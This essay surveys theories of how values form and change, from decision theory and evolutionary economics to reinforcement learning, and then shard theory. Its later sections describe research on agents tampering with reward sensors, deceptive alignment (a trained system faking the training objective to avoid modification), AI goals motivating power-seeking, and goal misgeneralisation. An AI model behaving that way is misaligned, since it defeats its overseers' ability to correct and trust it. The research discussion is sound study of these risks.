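An agent motivated only by sweetness prefers a sweet, unhealthy cake to a healthy one that isn't sweet. If health also starts to motivate it, this preference reverses. The agent need not have learned anything, since it may have known all along which cake was healthy. Dietrich and List describe someone who used to care about rich food but, after suffering from gallstones, chooses food by how healthy it is. In a related paper, Dietrich and List contrast such changes with the usual assumption that an agent's preferences change only when it gets new information.

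The model is flexible, but it does constrain an agent's preferences. Dietrich and List characterise it by two axioms. First, the agent must be indifferent between options that have the same motivating properties. Second, if a new property starts to motivate the agent, its preference between two options that both lack that property must stay the same. For example, an agent that starts caring about whether cakes contain nuts shouldn't change its ranking of two cakes without nuts. An observer could use these axioms to test the model only with an independent way of finding out what motivates the agent, which Dietrich and List leave to psychology.

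This agent can easily violate the reflection principle. Suppose it is thinking only about sweetness and values a sweet cake at 6. It knows that nine in ten sweet cakes are unhealthy, and that if it thought about health it would value a healthy sweet cake at 8 and an unhealthy one at 3. Its average valuation would be 0.1 × 8 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.5. If it expects to think about health before buying, London and Mohseni's principle requires it to value the cake at 3.5 now. Dietrich and List's model predicts that the average valuation will fall, but doesn't imply that either figure is correct.

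The model derives an agent's preference between two cakes from the agent's views about sweetness and health, but it doesn't explain where those views came from, because the weighing relation never changes. The philosopher Schwarz compares the model with multi-attribute utility theory, a standard approach in applied decision analysis, in which an option's utility also depends on its combination of properties. Dietrich and List add an account of how preferences shift as different properties come to mind.

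### Choosing to become someone else

London and Mohseni limit their results to commitments that an agent "already endorses" and can specify more precisely, and exclude experiences that transform a person. The philosopher L. A. Paul made such experiences famous in *Transformative Experience* (2014). She argues that becoming a parent teaches people something they couldn't have learned any other way, and may change what they care about. Someone deciding whether to have a child therefore can't assign a utility to being a parent by imagining it. Even if they could, it would be unclear whether their present or later values should count.

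The philosopher Richard Pettigrew thinks that expected utility theory can deal with both problems. Someone who doesn't know how much she would value being a parent can treat that utility as uncertain, as in adaptive utility theory, and use other parents' reports as evidence. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), he proposes that she deal with the change in her values by taking a weighted average of her different selves' utilities.

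Suppose a woman currently values being a parent at 4 and remaining childless at 6. If she has a child, she will come to value being a parent at 9. If she doesn't, her values will stay the same. If her present and future selves get equal weight, having a child is worth 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 9 = 6.5 and remaining childless is worth 6, so she should have a child. If her present self gets a weight of 0.7, having a child is worth 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 9 = 5.5, and she should remain childless.

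The answer depends on the weights and on putting both selves' utilities on a common scale, which was also a problem for Ada and Ben's committee. The reflection principle would settle the matter by requiring her to assign being a parent a value of 9 now. That would be right if parenthood showed her what she had always cared about. It is much harder to justify if parenthood makes her care about new things, since she would then have to adopt her future self's values just because she expects to have them. London and Mohseni are right to exclude such cases, but their equations don't distinguish these cases from ordinary refinement. In both, an agent thinks or lives a little longer and comes to value an act differently.

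### Situations nobody has valued before

The researcher Nora Ammann argues that people's values must sometimes really change. People have limited minds and aren't born knowing everything they might encounter, so the world is *open-ended* for them. Sooner or later they face situations they have never considered and have no view about. To act well, they have to form a new evaluation, and Ammann counts this as a change in their values.

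Ammann argues that a change in values is real if it could have gone differently. She imagines a child who hates all violence and might grow up to be a pacifist, or might come to believe that only a powerful state can keep violence down. If later experience decides between them, the child's hatred of violence didn't already contain either view. This is her reply to anyone who might say that the new value was latent all along. If every later value had been latent, the child would have needed some representation of everything it would ever care about.

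A different objection is that only superficial values change. Someone who wants a yellow box because they believe it contains chocolates will lose interest on finding it empty, but will still like chocolate. Perhaps a man who learns to love poetry has likewise just found another source of pleasure. Ammann answers that one can invent a deeper, fixed value to explain any change, so this kind of explanation is uninformative.

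Her answer is convincing about people, because nobody can write down the fixed value that supposedly explains all their later ones. But her argument doesn't show that *every* limited agent in an open-ended world must form new values. An agent can have a rule general enough to cover things it has never imagined. For example, a delivery robot that cares only about when parcels arrive can value crossing the first lawn it sees by how much time that would save. It may have to learn what a lawn is and how fast it can drive on grass, but its values don't have to change.

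## Reward functions chosen by selection

A delivery robot rewarded only for arriving on time may be unable to work out how crossing a lawn would affect its arrival time. Its designers may then get more punctual deliveries by also rewarding it for staying on the road. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) builds a theory of rewards on this idea. In this theory, a process outside the agent, such as evolution or a designer's search, compares reward functions by how well the agents that learn from them perform. The winning function may reward things that the process never measured.

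### An agent that looks one step ahead

Suppose the robot passes three junctions on its way to the customer. At each junction, one turning is right and the other loses the parcel. The robot has a correct map, but it can compare only the places that its next turning would lead to. If it gets a reward of 1 for a delivery and nothing otherwise, both turnings look equally good at each of the first two junctions, so it picks one at random. At the third it can see the customer's door, so it turns correctly. It delivers ½ × ½ × 1, or a quarter, of its parcels.

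Now suppose it also gets 0.1 for reaching the right place after the first junction, and another 0.1 after the second. Every correct turning now brings more reward than the wrong one, so the robot delivers every parcel. The extra rewards it needs depend on how far ahead it can look:

| Steps the robot can look ahead | Deliveries if it gets reward only for delivering | Extra rewards it needs |
|---|---|---|
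| 1 | 1/4 | One at each of the two places |
| 2 | 1/2 | One at either place |
| 3 or more | All | None |

The robot that looks one step ahead now values the two places separately from delivery. If the road beyond them closes and another route opens, it will still drive to the first place, because the next reward is there, and it will fail to deliver the parcel. A robot that could plan the whole trip would take the new route.

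### The optimal reward function

In Singh, Lewis and Barto's framework, *fitness* is a score F for the whole history of an agent's life. For the robot, it could be the number of parcels delivered. The agent may be born into any of a range of worlds, each with some probability, and a set R contains the reward functions it could have. The *optimal reward function* is the candidate whose learner achieves the highest expected fitness:

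r* = argmax over r in R of E[F(h)]

Here h is the history that results when an untrained agent learns from r in a randomly drawn world. In a longer account, *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010), Singh, Lewis and colleagues require R to include a *fitness-based* reward function, which rewards the agent for exactly what counts toward fitness. The optimal reward function can therefore never do worse than the fitness-based one, and may do better.

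The definition contains one search inside another. The outer search looks for a reward function, and in the inner search the agent uses that function to learn how to behave in its own world. Singh and colleagues expected the reward function to capture what all the worlds have in common, and the agent to learn what is specific to its own.

### Hunger and thirst

Their 2009 experiments used a grid of 36 squares, divided into four rooms by walls with gaps in them. In the hungry–thirsty world, one corner always has food and another always has water. The corners differ from world to world but stay the same throughout an agent's life. Eating stops hunger for one step, and each step without hunger adds 1 to fitness. Drinking adds nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent can't eat. After a drink, thirst returns with a probability of 0.1 at each step.

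The agents learned by *Q-learning*, a standard method in which the agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that will follow if it takes action a in state s. After each step it adjusts the estimate using the reward r it has just received and the next state s′:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) × Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max over b of Q(s′, b)]

The learning rate α sets the size of the adjustment, and γ, here 0.99, makes later rewards count for less. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigned a number between −1 and 1 to every combination of hunger and thirst. Each agent lived for 75,000 steps. The best function was:

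| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Fitness does not differ between the two columns, but this function gives a hungry agent 0.04 more reward when it isn't thirsty. Singh and colleagues found that every function that beat the best fitness-based one penalised thirst in hungry agents, and that fitness was highest with a penalty of 0.04. Some other functions kept agents free of thirst for much more of their lives, but made drinking so rewarding that the agents ate too little.

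The bottom row is odd, since an agent that has just eaten gets more reward if it is thirsty. Singh and colleagues reasonably set those states aside because agents were so rarely in them, but the oddity points to a general weakness of selection as a source of values. States that rarely occur have little effect on fitness, so their rewards can be almost arbitrary.

The negative numbers in the top row also matter, because these learners start with estimates close to zero. If ordinary steps bring a small penalty, any action the agent has tried soon looks worse than one it hasn't, so it explores. Functions that rewarded eating and gave zero for everything else did very badly, presumably because they didn't encourage exploration in this way. For an ideal maximiser that lives indefinitely, subtracting the same amount from every reward would change nothing, just as adding five to every utility changed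 none of the delivery robot's choices.

### Practising on empty boxes

In another experiment, the grid had a box in each of two corners. A closed box always contained food. When the agent opened a box, it stayed half-open for one step, and the food escaped unless the agent ate it during that step. An open box closed again with a probability of 0.1 per step. Fitness was the number of meals. The 54,000 candidate reward functions could depend on hunger and on whether each box was open, half-open or closed.

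In one version, the agents lived for 20,000 steps and the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000, so agents could not gain fitness during the first half of their lives. The best reward function still gave hungry agents −0.01 when a box was half-open and −0.05 otherwise. Agents with this function spent their early lives opening boxes. When food appeared, they already knew where the boxes were and how to open them, and they began eating at close to their full rate. Agents with the best fitness-based function had to learn all this after the food appeared.

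An open box closed after ten steps on average, and walking to the other box usually took fewer, so the best policy was to go back and forth. Agents with the best reward function did so, but those with the fitness-based function mostly waited beside one box. As with water, the reward could be excessive. Some functions led agents to keep both boxes open even more of the time, but those agents often didn't stop to eat.

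Psychologists would call the early box-opening *intrinsically motivated*, meaning that the agent does it for its own sake. Monkeys will work for hours on mechanical puzzles without any reward, and hungry rats will sometimes explore a new space before eating. Children explore very soon after birth, and animals don't lose interest in exploring when it stops leading to food, whereas they do lose interest in learned rewards. These findings count against an older theory that animals learn to like such activities because food has followed them in the past. The box experiment shows how selection could build in an intrinsic motive directly. Singh and colleagues conclude that intrinsic and ordinary motives differ only in degree, since even eating and sex only predict reproductive success.

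### A bird with the wrong model

The 2010 paper adds an agent that plans well but has a wrong model of its world. A bird lives on a grid of nine squares that form three dead-end corridors, with a worm at the end of one of them. When the bird eats the worm, another appears in one of the other two corridors. The bird can see a worm only from the worm's square. It builds a model from experience and always follows the best plan according to that model. But the model assumes that what happens next depends only on what the bird observes now, so it doesn't track which corridors the bird has already checked.

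The candidate reward functions combined a reward for eating with a reward for doing something in a square that the bird hadn't done there recently. Over lives of 10,000 steps, the average results were:

| Reward | Worms eaten |
|---|---|
| Eating only | 1.1 |
| None, so the bird moves at random | 60.5 |
| The best mixture | 408.7 |

When the bird was rewarded only for eating, its model wrongly predicted food where the bird had found food before, and the bird got stuck. It would have done far better by wandering. The best mixture of rewards put a weight of 0.989 on novelty and 0.147 on eating. The bird's model was still just as wrong, but the reward for novelty made the bird go round the corridors systematically.

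### Why reward and fitness come apart

All these agents have some limit that makes fitness a poor reward signal. The robot can't see far enough ahead, the box-opener's life is too short, and the bird's model leaves out something important. Values distinct from fitness are useful because they compensate for such limits. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that rewarding the box-opener only for meals would be enough if it had unlimited time in an unchanging world, a suitable description of its situation, and a learning method that was certain to find the best policy.

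This distinguishes optimal rewards from *shaping rewards*, which designers add to speed up learning without changing which policy is best. Adding shaping rewards is equivalent to giving the agent different initial estimates, so their influence fades as it learns. The bird needs a reward for novelty throughout its life, because more experience wouldn't correct its model, and the box-opener needs a reward that lasts until the food arrives.

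Reinforcement learning textbooks warn designers against rewarding agents for anything but success, because an agent may learn to collect the intermediate rewards and never reach the goal. Singh and colleagues still consider this good advice for a person writing a reward function by guesswork. Their own functions came from a long search that discarded the ones with this fault. The narrow range of useful thirst penalties suggests how easily a guess could go wrong.

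### Why people don't just want descendants

Economists had asked a similar question about humans some years earlier: why do people enjoy food, sex and company for their own sake if natural selection favours those who leave more descendants? In *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior* (2001), Robson answers that people have children too infrequently to learn from them. He considers an individual who must repeatedly choose between two unfamiliar options, each of which yields an unpredictable amount of food, where more food means more expected offspring.

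Suppose a woman spends five years at each of two hunting grounds, and her chance of having a surviving child each year is 0.3 at one and 0.2 at the other. If she chooses between them by counting her children, and tosses a coin when the numbers are equal, she will choose the worse ground about 36% of the time. But if the better ground provides more food almost every day, a woman who simply enjoys eating will identify it within weeks. Her appetite is a useful guide because selection shaped it over many generations in which food led to children.

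Robson proves that a simple rule of thumb eventually does as well as possible for any two options if its utility function equals the expected offspring from each amount of food. He also proves a converse in *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?* (2001), showing that any rule that succeeds for every pair of options must choose as though it used this utility function.

An animal could instead have a fixed instinct for every choice it might face. For 100 foods offered in pairs, that would take 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 instincts, while a utility function needs only 100 numbers. Robson also compares utility to the points used by the chess program Deep Blue. The program couldn't search Shannon's whole tree of moves, so it gave points to pieces and positions that usually lead to a win.

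Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, explain that people have a preference for food because a long evolutionary history has established that food is good for them, while only the individual knows where to find it today. Singh and colleagues' experiments had a similar division, in which selection supplied the dislike of thirst and each agent learned the way to the water.

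### Utility as a correction for mistakes

Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, work out how much an agent should enjoy an action that is only a means. Their agent accepts or rejects an option, such as food. If it accepts, it succeeds in reproducing with probability p, and if it rejects, with probability q. It gets a utility of 1 for success and an extra utility y for the act of accepting. It estimates p and q from noisy signals. Let δ be its estimate of p − q, so that it accepts when y + δ > 0. Selection then favours the y for which

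E[p − q | δ = −y] = 0

The agent should be undecided exactly when the two choices really are equally good on average. If it reads its signals correctly, then y = 0, and it should care only about success.

In one of their examples, p is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the agent sees it exactly. The true q is always 1/3, but the agent's signal about q is a random number between 0 and 1, which it takes at face value. When the agent thinks the choices are equal, accepting is better by 1/6 on average. The best y is 1/3, which lets the agent succeed about 52.5% of the time, compared with 50% when y = 0. An agent that knew q would succeed about 55.6% of the time, so a liking for food only partly makes up for the missing knowledge.

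On this account, how much an agent enjoys something depends on the size of the agent's error in cases where it is close to undecided, not on how important the thing is. A vital action needs no utility of its own if the agent already understands what it leads to.

Samuelson and Swinkels argue that evolution adjusts tastes instead of correcting beliefs because small mutations can easily make people like carrots a little more, whereas building knowledge of vitamin A into a brain would be far harder. They model this difficulty by making the agent interpret every signal by the same rule. They concede that this is unrealistic taken literally, but their argument requires only that people's ways of forming beliefs be coarser than the situations they face.

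The same reasoning can explain temptation. Suppose the best extra utility for eating a steak is 0.1 when the agent would have to hunt for it and 0.4 when the steak is already in front of it, because the agent judges the risks of hunting better than the risk of famine. If y must be the same in both cases, selection can set it to 0.1 and add a penalty of 0.3 for leaving a visible steak uneaten. The agent will then prefer not to see a steak it isn't going to eat. Samuelson and Swinkels give the example of people who put the cashews away before dinner because they would most like to have no nuts on the table, would next prefer to eat them, and would least like to look at them without eating. So selection can favour values that depend on which options are available, as well as on what the agent ends up with.

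### Happiness that adapts

Selection may also favour utilities that change with circumstances. Robson imagines an animal that compares two random amounts of food but registers each only as "high" or "low", and guesses when both feel the same. If the dividing line is at the median, the animal chooses wrongly a quarter of the time. If 90% of amounts fall below the line, it chooses wrongly 41% of the time. An animal that moves to a place with more food therefore does better if its line moves up. There is some direct evidence for such adjustment. Léon Tremblay and Wolfram Schultz reported in 1999 that certain neurons in monkeys respond to whichever of two rewards the monkey prefers, so the same reward can produce a strong response in one pairing and a weak one in another.

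Rayo and Becker (2007), in *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness*, treat happiness as a measuring instrument. In the 2005 draft, they assume that happiness has a highest and a lowest level, here 1 and 0, and that people can't distinguish options whose expected happiness is too similar. Rayo and Becker show that the best happiness function is then a single step, which gives 1 if the result reaches a reference point and 0 otherwise. The reference point is close to the result a person can expect from her best choice.

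Suppose one tree yields 52 pieces of fruit on average and another yields 50, each with a standard deviation of 5. If happiness rises evenly from 0 for no fruit to 1 for 100 pieces, the trees differ by only 0.02 in expected happiness, which a person might not notice. If happiness instead jumps from 0 to 1 at 52 pieces, she has a 50% chance of being happy with the better tree and about a 34% chance with the other.

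The reference point has to change with her prospects. In one of Rayo and Becker's cases, it equals what she got last time plus any increase in what her neighbours got. If she collects 10 pieces of fruit every year and her neighbours' average rises from 8 to 11, she needs 13 to be happy that year. If her neighbours then stay at 11, she needs only 10 the next year. Average happiness stays the same however much fruit everyone collects, because happiness in the model serves to guide choices.

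### What the models take for granted

In all these models the researchers supply the measure of success. Singh and colleagues also chose the range of worlds and the candidate rewards. Their search could find the better reward function, which penalises thirst, only because they had given the agent a thirst sense and allowed rewards to depend on it. Dewey's agent was similarly limited to its pool of utility functions. Singh and colleagues' search was also nearly exhaustive, which is possible for 3,240 functions of two yes-or-no features but not for anything like a human being's possible motives.

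The economists mostly calculate which reward function selection would end with, without modelling the search for it. Rayo and Becker also limit their claims to the hunter-gatherer conditions in which human emotions evolved. A reward function that was best for those conditions may work poorly now, as the struggle not to overeat suggests. Vromen (2003), in *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*, objects that Robson's scenarios ignore useful distinctions made in other evolutionary theories, and that human behaviour looks somewhat different once we include them.

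Even with these limits, the models show how a creature could come to have a motive that nobody intended and that isn't part of its measure of success, which the theories of refinement and value learning don't explain. But the motive is new only to the lineage, because each agent in the grid has the same reward function from birth to death. The models therefore don't describe an individual whose values change as it learns.

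These models also specify which reward signal selection would favour, not what an agent trained on that signal comes to want. The hungry–thirsty agent learns to walk to the water, but this doesn't tell us whether it values water, relief from thirst or the reward itself. An agent that valued the reward itself might switch off its thirst sensor if it found a way to.

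## Shard theory: values built up by reinforcement

Shard theory is a proposed explanation of what an agent comes to want as it learns from reward. Alex Turner, then at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, and Quintin Pope, then a doctoral student at Oregon State University, set it out in 2022. They claim that reward strengthens whatever thinking led to it, so an agent comes to value the things it was thinking about when the reward arrived, and usually not the reward itself.

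According to David Udell's *Shard Theory* (2022), the research aims to explain how a learner's values depend on its *reinforcement schedule*, meaning which actions bring reward and when. The theory covers people as well as AI systems. AXRP introduced a 2023 interview with Pope by describing the theory as a perspective focused on what AI training has in common with human learning within a lifetime.

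### One step of training

Suppose the delivery robot comes to a lawn and can go around it or drive across. It gives the two actions scores s₁ and s₂ and turns the scores into probabilities:

P(around) = exp(s₁) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂))

Both scores start at 0, so each action has a probability of 0.50. The robot happens to go around and receives a reward of 1. Turner had in mind *policy-gradient* training, which raises the score of the chosen action by

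learning rate × reward × (1 − the action's probability)

and lowers the other score by learning rate × reward × that other action's probability. With a learning rate of 1, s₁ rises to 0.5 and s₂ falls to −0.5. The probability of going around is now 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73.

Reward enters this calculation only as a multiplier. A reward of 2 would have raised the probability to 0.88, a reward of 0 would have left it at 0.50, and −1 would have lowered it to 0.27. The training program used the reward to change the scores, but the robot chooses its next action from the scores alone, so it needs no representation of reward.

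In a neural network, the scores depend on what the network detects. Suppose each action's score is a sum of weights, one for every feature in view, and that a red fence stood beside the lawn. The update then changes the weights for grass and for the fence equally, because both features were active, and leaves all the others alone:

| What the robot sees next time | Probability of going around |
|---|---|
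| Grass and a red fence | 0.88 |
| Grass only | 0.73 |
| A red fence only | 0.73 |
| Neither | 0.50 |

A single reward has created an influence on the robot's decisions that is active only in some situations. Turner and Pope call such an influence a *shard*. The robot has also started to avoid red fences, which nobody meant to teach it.

The same arithmetic also applies to a feature about reward. If the robot had been thinking "the sensor on the door will register this" when it turned, training would have strengthened that thought too. So Turner's conclusion also depends on the claim that such thoughts usually come late. An untrained robot has no reason to think about the sensor, and by the time it understands what the sensor does, it will already have other values. If it cares about lawns by then, it can foresee that tripping the sensor would train it to trip sensors and stop caring about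 lawns. It has the same reason to leave the sensor alone as the paperclip agent had to refuse the staples pill.

AIXI would trip the sensor, because it is defined to maximise reward. Turner accepts this but doubts that real training produces anything like AIXI. Theorems guarantee that some learning algorithms eventually find the policy with the most reward, but only if the agent tries every action often enough. Real agents may not meet this condition, since a person who has heard about cocaine can decide never to try it, and a robot that tried everything would soon wreck itself.

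People are an awkward case for Turner. He thinks most people offered a choice between a pizza without the pleasure of eating it and the pleasure without the pizza would take the pleasure, unless they were very hungry. He concludes that people value something like reward, though mostly not above everything else. In slides on what reward corresponds to in humans, de Font Reaulx identifies two opposing demands on it. It must be simple enough to match the brain's innate signals, but also something an agent basically tries to achieve. Shard theory drops the second demand. It holds that reward causes updates, and that people try to achieve whatever those updates have led them to value.

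### Nine claims

In December 2022 Lawrence Chan, an AI safety researcher outside the group, summarised the theory as nine claims:

1. An agent is made up of shards, which are learned influences on its decisions that are active only in certain contexts.
2. Most shards concern things in the agent's world model, such as juice, and not raw sensations or reward.
3. Active shards "bid" for plans, in ways that past reinforcement has shaped.
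4. The reward function is a poor description of what the trained agent pursues.
5. Shards that plan towards a goal in every context take control from shards that work like reflexes.
6. An agent's values depend heavily on the order of its experiences and rather little on its architecture.
7. Developers can reliably shape those values through the reinforcement schedule.
8. Developers don't have to make the agent pursue the reward function itself, because an imperfect reward can still produce good values.
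9. The theory is a good account of how human values form.

Turner and Pope's main example is a baby who happens to taste juice. The sweetness triggers reward, which strengthens whatever made the baby grab the pouch. Later rewards strengthen turning towards a pouch, crawling to one, and guessing where one might be. By then the baby has a concept of juice, and the juice shard favours plans that lead to juice according to the baby's world model. Unlike the members of Wentworth's committee, this shard doesn't need to plan or have its own utility function. It may do no more than bring juice to mind when a pouch is in sight.

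A reader of the original essay pointed out that the bidding between shards closely resembles an account of decision-making in lampreys. Regions of the lamprey's brain each specialise in one behaviour, such as fleeing or attaching to a rock, and send signals whose strength depends on the circumstances. The striatum lets the strongest signal through. This supports the idea of bidding, but it's no evidence that reinforcement builds the shards, because a lamprey's behaviours are largely inherited.

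To illustrate the claim about control, suppose an agent follows each of two shards with a probability that depends on their scores, by the same formula as the robot's two actions. One shard plans ahead to keep the agent healthy. The other is a craving for sweets, which is never reinforced because the health shard steers the agent away from sweet shops. If the health shard's score climbs from 0 to 3 while the craving's stays at 0, the craving's share of decisions falls from 50% to about 5%. Chan agrees that agents should become more coherent over time, but thinks their shards might merge rather than compete for control.

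Chan disagrees mainly about reward. The robot learned to avoid fences because every lawn it had seen had one. If training includes lawns without fences, the fence will stop predicting reward and the robot will learn to rely on other features. Chan argues that as AI developers train systems on more kinds of task, fewer features will coincide perfectly with reward, until the best remaining strategy is to pursue reward directly. He therefore considers "the agent maximises reward" a decent first approximation, as Newton's mechanics is to Einstein's.

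Turner replies that selecting for reward selects equally for anything that always accompanies it. If the robot gets reward exactly when it finishes a delivery, training can't favour a robot that wants reward over one that wants finished deliveries. He adds that evolution selected for offspring and produced people who mostly want other things. This answers the claim that reward *must* become the goal, but it doesn't answer Chan when a system is trained on deliveries, sonnets and proofs, because wanting reward applies to all three tasks and wanting finished deliveries applies to only one.

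The claims about predictability have less support. Early experience can matter. For example, a robot that initially expects nothing from either route, and always takes the one with the higher estimate, will never discover that the bridge is worth 8 if it tries the road first and gets 6. But if values depend on so many accidents, it is harder to believe that developers can choose them reliably. Chan cites small networks trained to do addition on a circular scale, like a clock face. They solve the problem with waves of a few frequencies, and those frequencies changed with the random numbers the network started from, even when the data stayed the same. The number of frequencies also depended on the architecture. A small transformer used three to five, while a simpler type of network of similar size used up to 50. Learning addition is very different from acquiring values, but here researchers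 could inspect the networks and check what they had learned.

Turner sketched a training schedule for an AI that would care about diamonds. Nate Soares objected that such training would produce an unintelligent robot that steers towards diamonds. The values that matter are those the system will have after it learns to think in general, and a schedule of early rewards may be a poor guide to them.

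### How reflexes could become one goal

Thane Ruthenis's *Value Formation* (2022) describes that later stage. It is probably the most detailed account of how a bundle of shards could turn into an agent with a single goal.

The environment is a causal graph. The agent observes some of its variables and sets others by acting, and a function of a third group determines its reward. A training process improves the agent in small steps, keeping only changes that help immediately. The agent already has a world model, itself a causal graph, which can contain both atoms and spiders. It also has *heuristics*, functions of the form

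h: Mₛ → Aₛ

Each heuristic takes part of the world model, Mₛ, as input and outputs recommended settings for some of the actions, Aₛ. An example is "if there is grass ahead, turn". Together the heuristics do much better than chance, but the environment is too complicated for them to be enough.

Training builds a *general-purpose search*, which could serve any goal. The search takes the world model and a list of variables with target values, and outputs the set of actions that would, according to the model, bring those variables closest to their targets.

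Ruthenis argues that training won't make reward the goal of the search, even though reward is the obvious choice. One reason is that the heuristics contain knowledge that the world model lacks. The robot turns away from grass without representing why this helps, and a search that ignored the heuristic would lose the benefit. Another is that connecting the search to an accurate representation of reward would take many changes that bring no benefit until all of them are in place. It is easier to connect the search to the heuristics, which already share a channel that shows how strongly each is active. At first the heuristics control the search. They set its problems, override its answers, or stop it from considering some plans, much as fear keeps people from thinking about certain options.

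The search then starts to reverse-engineer the heuristics, because knowing their purpose makes the search more useful. It can test a heuristic on imaginary situations and observe the output. Ruthenis later gave the example of someone camping in a forest who hears crunching sounds at night and is suddenly alert without knowing why. By reflecting, she can work out that the reaction protects her from ambush. Once avoiding ambush is an explicit goal, she can also watch for odd smells or movement in the grass, and teach all this to someone else.

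The last stage is *value compilation*, in which the agent replaces several goals with a broader one. Suppose the robot has one heuristic against leaving tracks on grass, with a loss of 2 per track, and another against making noise at night, with a loss of 3 per noise. The robot notices that its customers' annoyance equals 2 × tracks + 3 × noises, concludes that avoiding annoyance was the point of both heuristics, and starts pursuing that directly. Its behavior stays the same on the streets it knows. But if it moves to a town where nobody minds tracks, it counts each track as a loss of 0 instead of 2 and drives across the lawn. It has lost a value that training gave it, without any further reward or punishment.

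When an agent can't find a common purpose behind some of its goals, it has to trade them off by their strengths. If one goal is always outweighed, the agent can break it into the purposes it served and look for another way to meet them. For example, a smoker who cares more about her health than about smoking might work out that smoking helped her relax and feel cool, and look for something else that does both.

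The order of a person's experiences affects the values she forms. Someone who lives where spiders are rare may enjoy pictures of them and facts about them, and conclude that she likes spiders. If she then moves somewhere with many spiders and they frighten her, she may decide that she likes them from a distance, or try to suppress the fear. If she had experienced all three reactions at once, she might have concluded only that spiders are interesting but horrible.

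*Value Formation* states some of this precisely and argues for the rest in words:

| Step | How the essay supports it |
|---|---|
| The environment and world model are causal graphs | Definition |
| Heuristics map parts of the model to actions | Definition |
| General-purpose search finds actions for any targets | Definition of inputs and outputs, without an algorithm |
| Training produces a unified world model and a shared channel | Informal argument |
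| Training connects the search to the heuristics, not to reward | Informal argument |
| The search recovers a goal from each heuristic | Informal argument |
| Two goals merge into one | A procedure in outline, with no general rule for conflicts |
| The agent ends with a single goal | Informal argument |

Ruthenis lists the missing proofs, including a proof that dividing a trained system into "heuristics" is meaningful, and asks for a more formal description of the value-formation algorithm. The essay contains no theorem linking a reward function to a final goal.

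A comment published with the essay questions the order of the steps. The commenter thinks heuristics that use a planner were probably there from the start, so training wouldn't need to connect a separate search to them later. The commenter also rejects the argument that an agent with several goals must merge them to avoid exploitation. Thornley and Petersen's results on incomplete preferences support this objection by showing that an agent can avoid exploitation without a single utility function.

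A deeper difficulty with the reverse-engineering step is that the same heuristics can fit more than one goal. The robot's two heuristics fit "avoid annoying customers" and "leave the street as you found it" equally well, but a robot with the second goal would stay off the lawn in the new town. Testing the heuristics on imaginary situations won't settle which goal is right, because an agent interpreting its own reflexes is in the same position as someone watching the tea drinker. Ruthenis accepts that several final goals may be consistent with the same heuristics. If so, compilation involves a choice that the agent's past doesn't determine, which makes it one of the few models here in which an agent could form a value instead of discovering one.

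Ruthenis concluded that even if developers gave an AI a shard that makes it care about people, the AI might decide that people were only an instance of something more general that it valued, as a vain man may realise that he wanted status all along and swap his cars for a yacht. Ruthenis suggested deleting the heuristics as soon as the search has formed and connecting the search directly to a goal the developers have chosen, but nobody knows how to do this in a large network.

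### Simpler values and learned optimisers

Richard Ngo describes a similar process, *value systematization*, in which an agent learns to represent its earlier values as special cases of simpler, broader values. Someone brought up to tell the truth, keep promises and help neighbours might come to see all three as ways of making people's lives go better. Ngo considers this the most plausible way for an advanced AI to acquire a large-scale goal that would give it a reason to take power.

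His account requires only a preference for simple explanations that extends to the agent's own values, not a separate search that examines heuristics. This makes it easier to believe, but it is also harder to test because the definition doesn't specify how to measure simplicity. As in the tea drinker example, the simplest summary of someone's behaviour may be one that nobody would recognise as what that person wants. An agent also has to decide what to do when the simple value conflicts with an old one. For example, the person who reduced honesty to welfare may have to choose whether to tell a kind lie.

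Both accounts came after *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced much of the vocabulary for this problem. They call a trained system a *mesa-optimizer* if it searches for ways to achieve some objective. Training selects the system by one objective, but the system may pursue another that gave the same results in training. It might have learned a proxy, like the fence. It might also understand the training objective and satisfy it only to avoid modification, which they call *deceptive alignment*. The paper explains why the two objectives can differ and which conditions make a learned search more likely, but it says much less about where the learned objective comes from. Ruthenis and Ngo propose how it forms, while Turner and Pope doubt that an agent needs a single objective.

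### Networks that pursued something else

In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues showed that reinforcement learning can produce an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal, a failure they called *goal misgeneralisation*. They trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game with computer-generated levels, and rewarded them for reaching a coin at the far right. When the coin was moved elsewhere, the agents still jumped over obstacles and dodged enemies, but they often ran past the coin to the end of the level. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made this much less common.

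In another of their games, agents needed keys to open chests and were rewarded only for opening chests. Keys were scarce during training. When keys were plentiful, the agents collected more than they could use. They had learned to pursue a means for its own sake, as one would expect from shard theory, though the theory didn't predict in advance that agents in the coin game would learn to run right rather than to reach the coin.

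In 2023, Turner and colleagues studied the internals of one of Langosco's networks, which had learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top right corner. When the cheese could be anywhere in the maze, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner, depending on the layout. They found eleven channels, groups of units partway through the network, that tracked the cheese's location. By editing these channels, they could partly redirect the network towards a place they chose.

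This is the best direct evidence for shards so far. The network pursued more than one goal, context influenced which one it pursued, and at least one goal had an identifiable cause inside the network. But Turner's group studied the network after training and didn't track how either goal formed, so the experiment supports the claim that agents are made of shards more than the claim that reinforcement builds them. The network was also tiny by current standards and had learned a single task.

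### What training does to language models

Unlike the maze network, a language model has already been trained on text about reward when reinforcement learning begins. It can therefore use the concept of reward in its reasoning from the first step, and training can then strengthen that reasoning. Turner conceded in 2025 that he had missed this, and he now considers reward-seeking AI more likely than he did in 2022.

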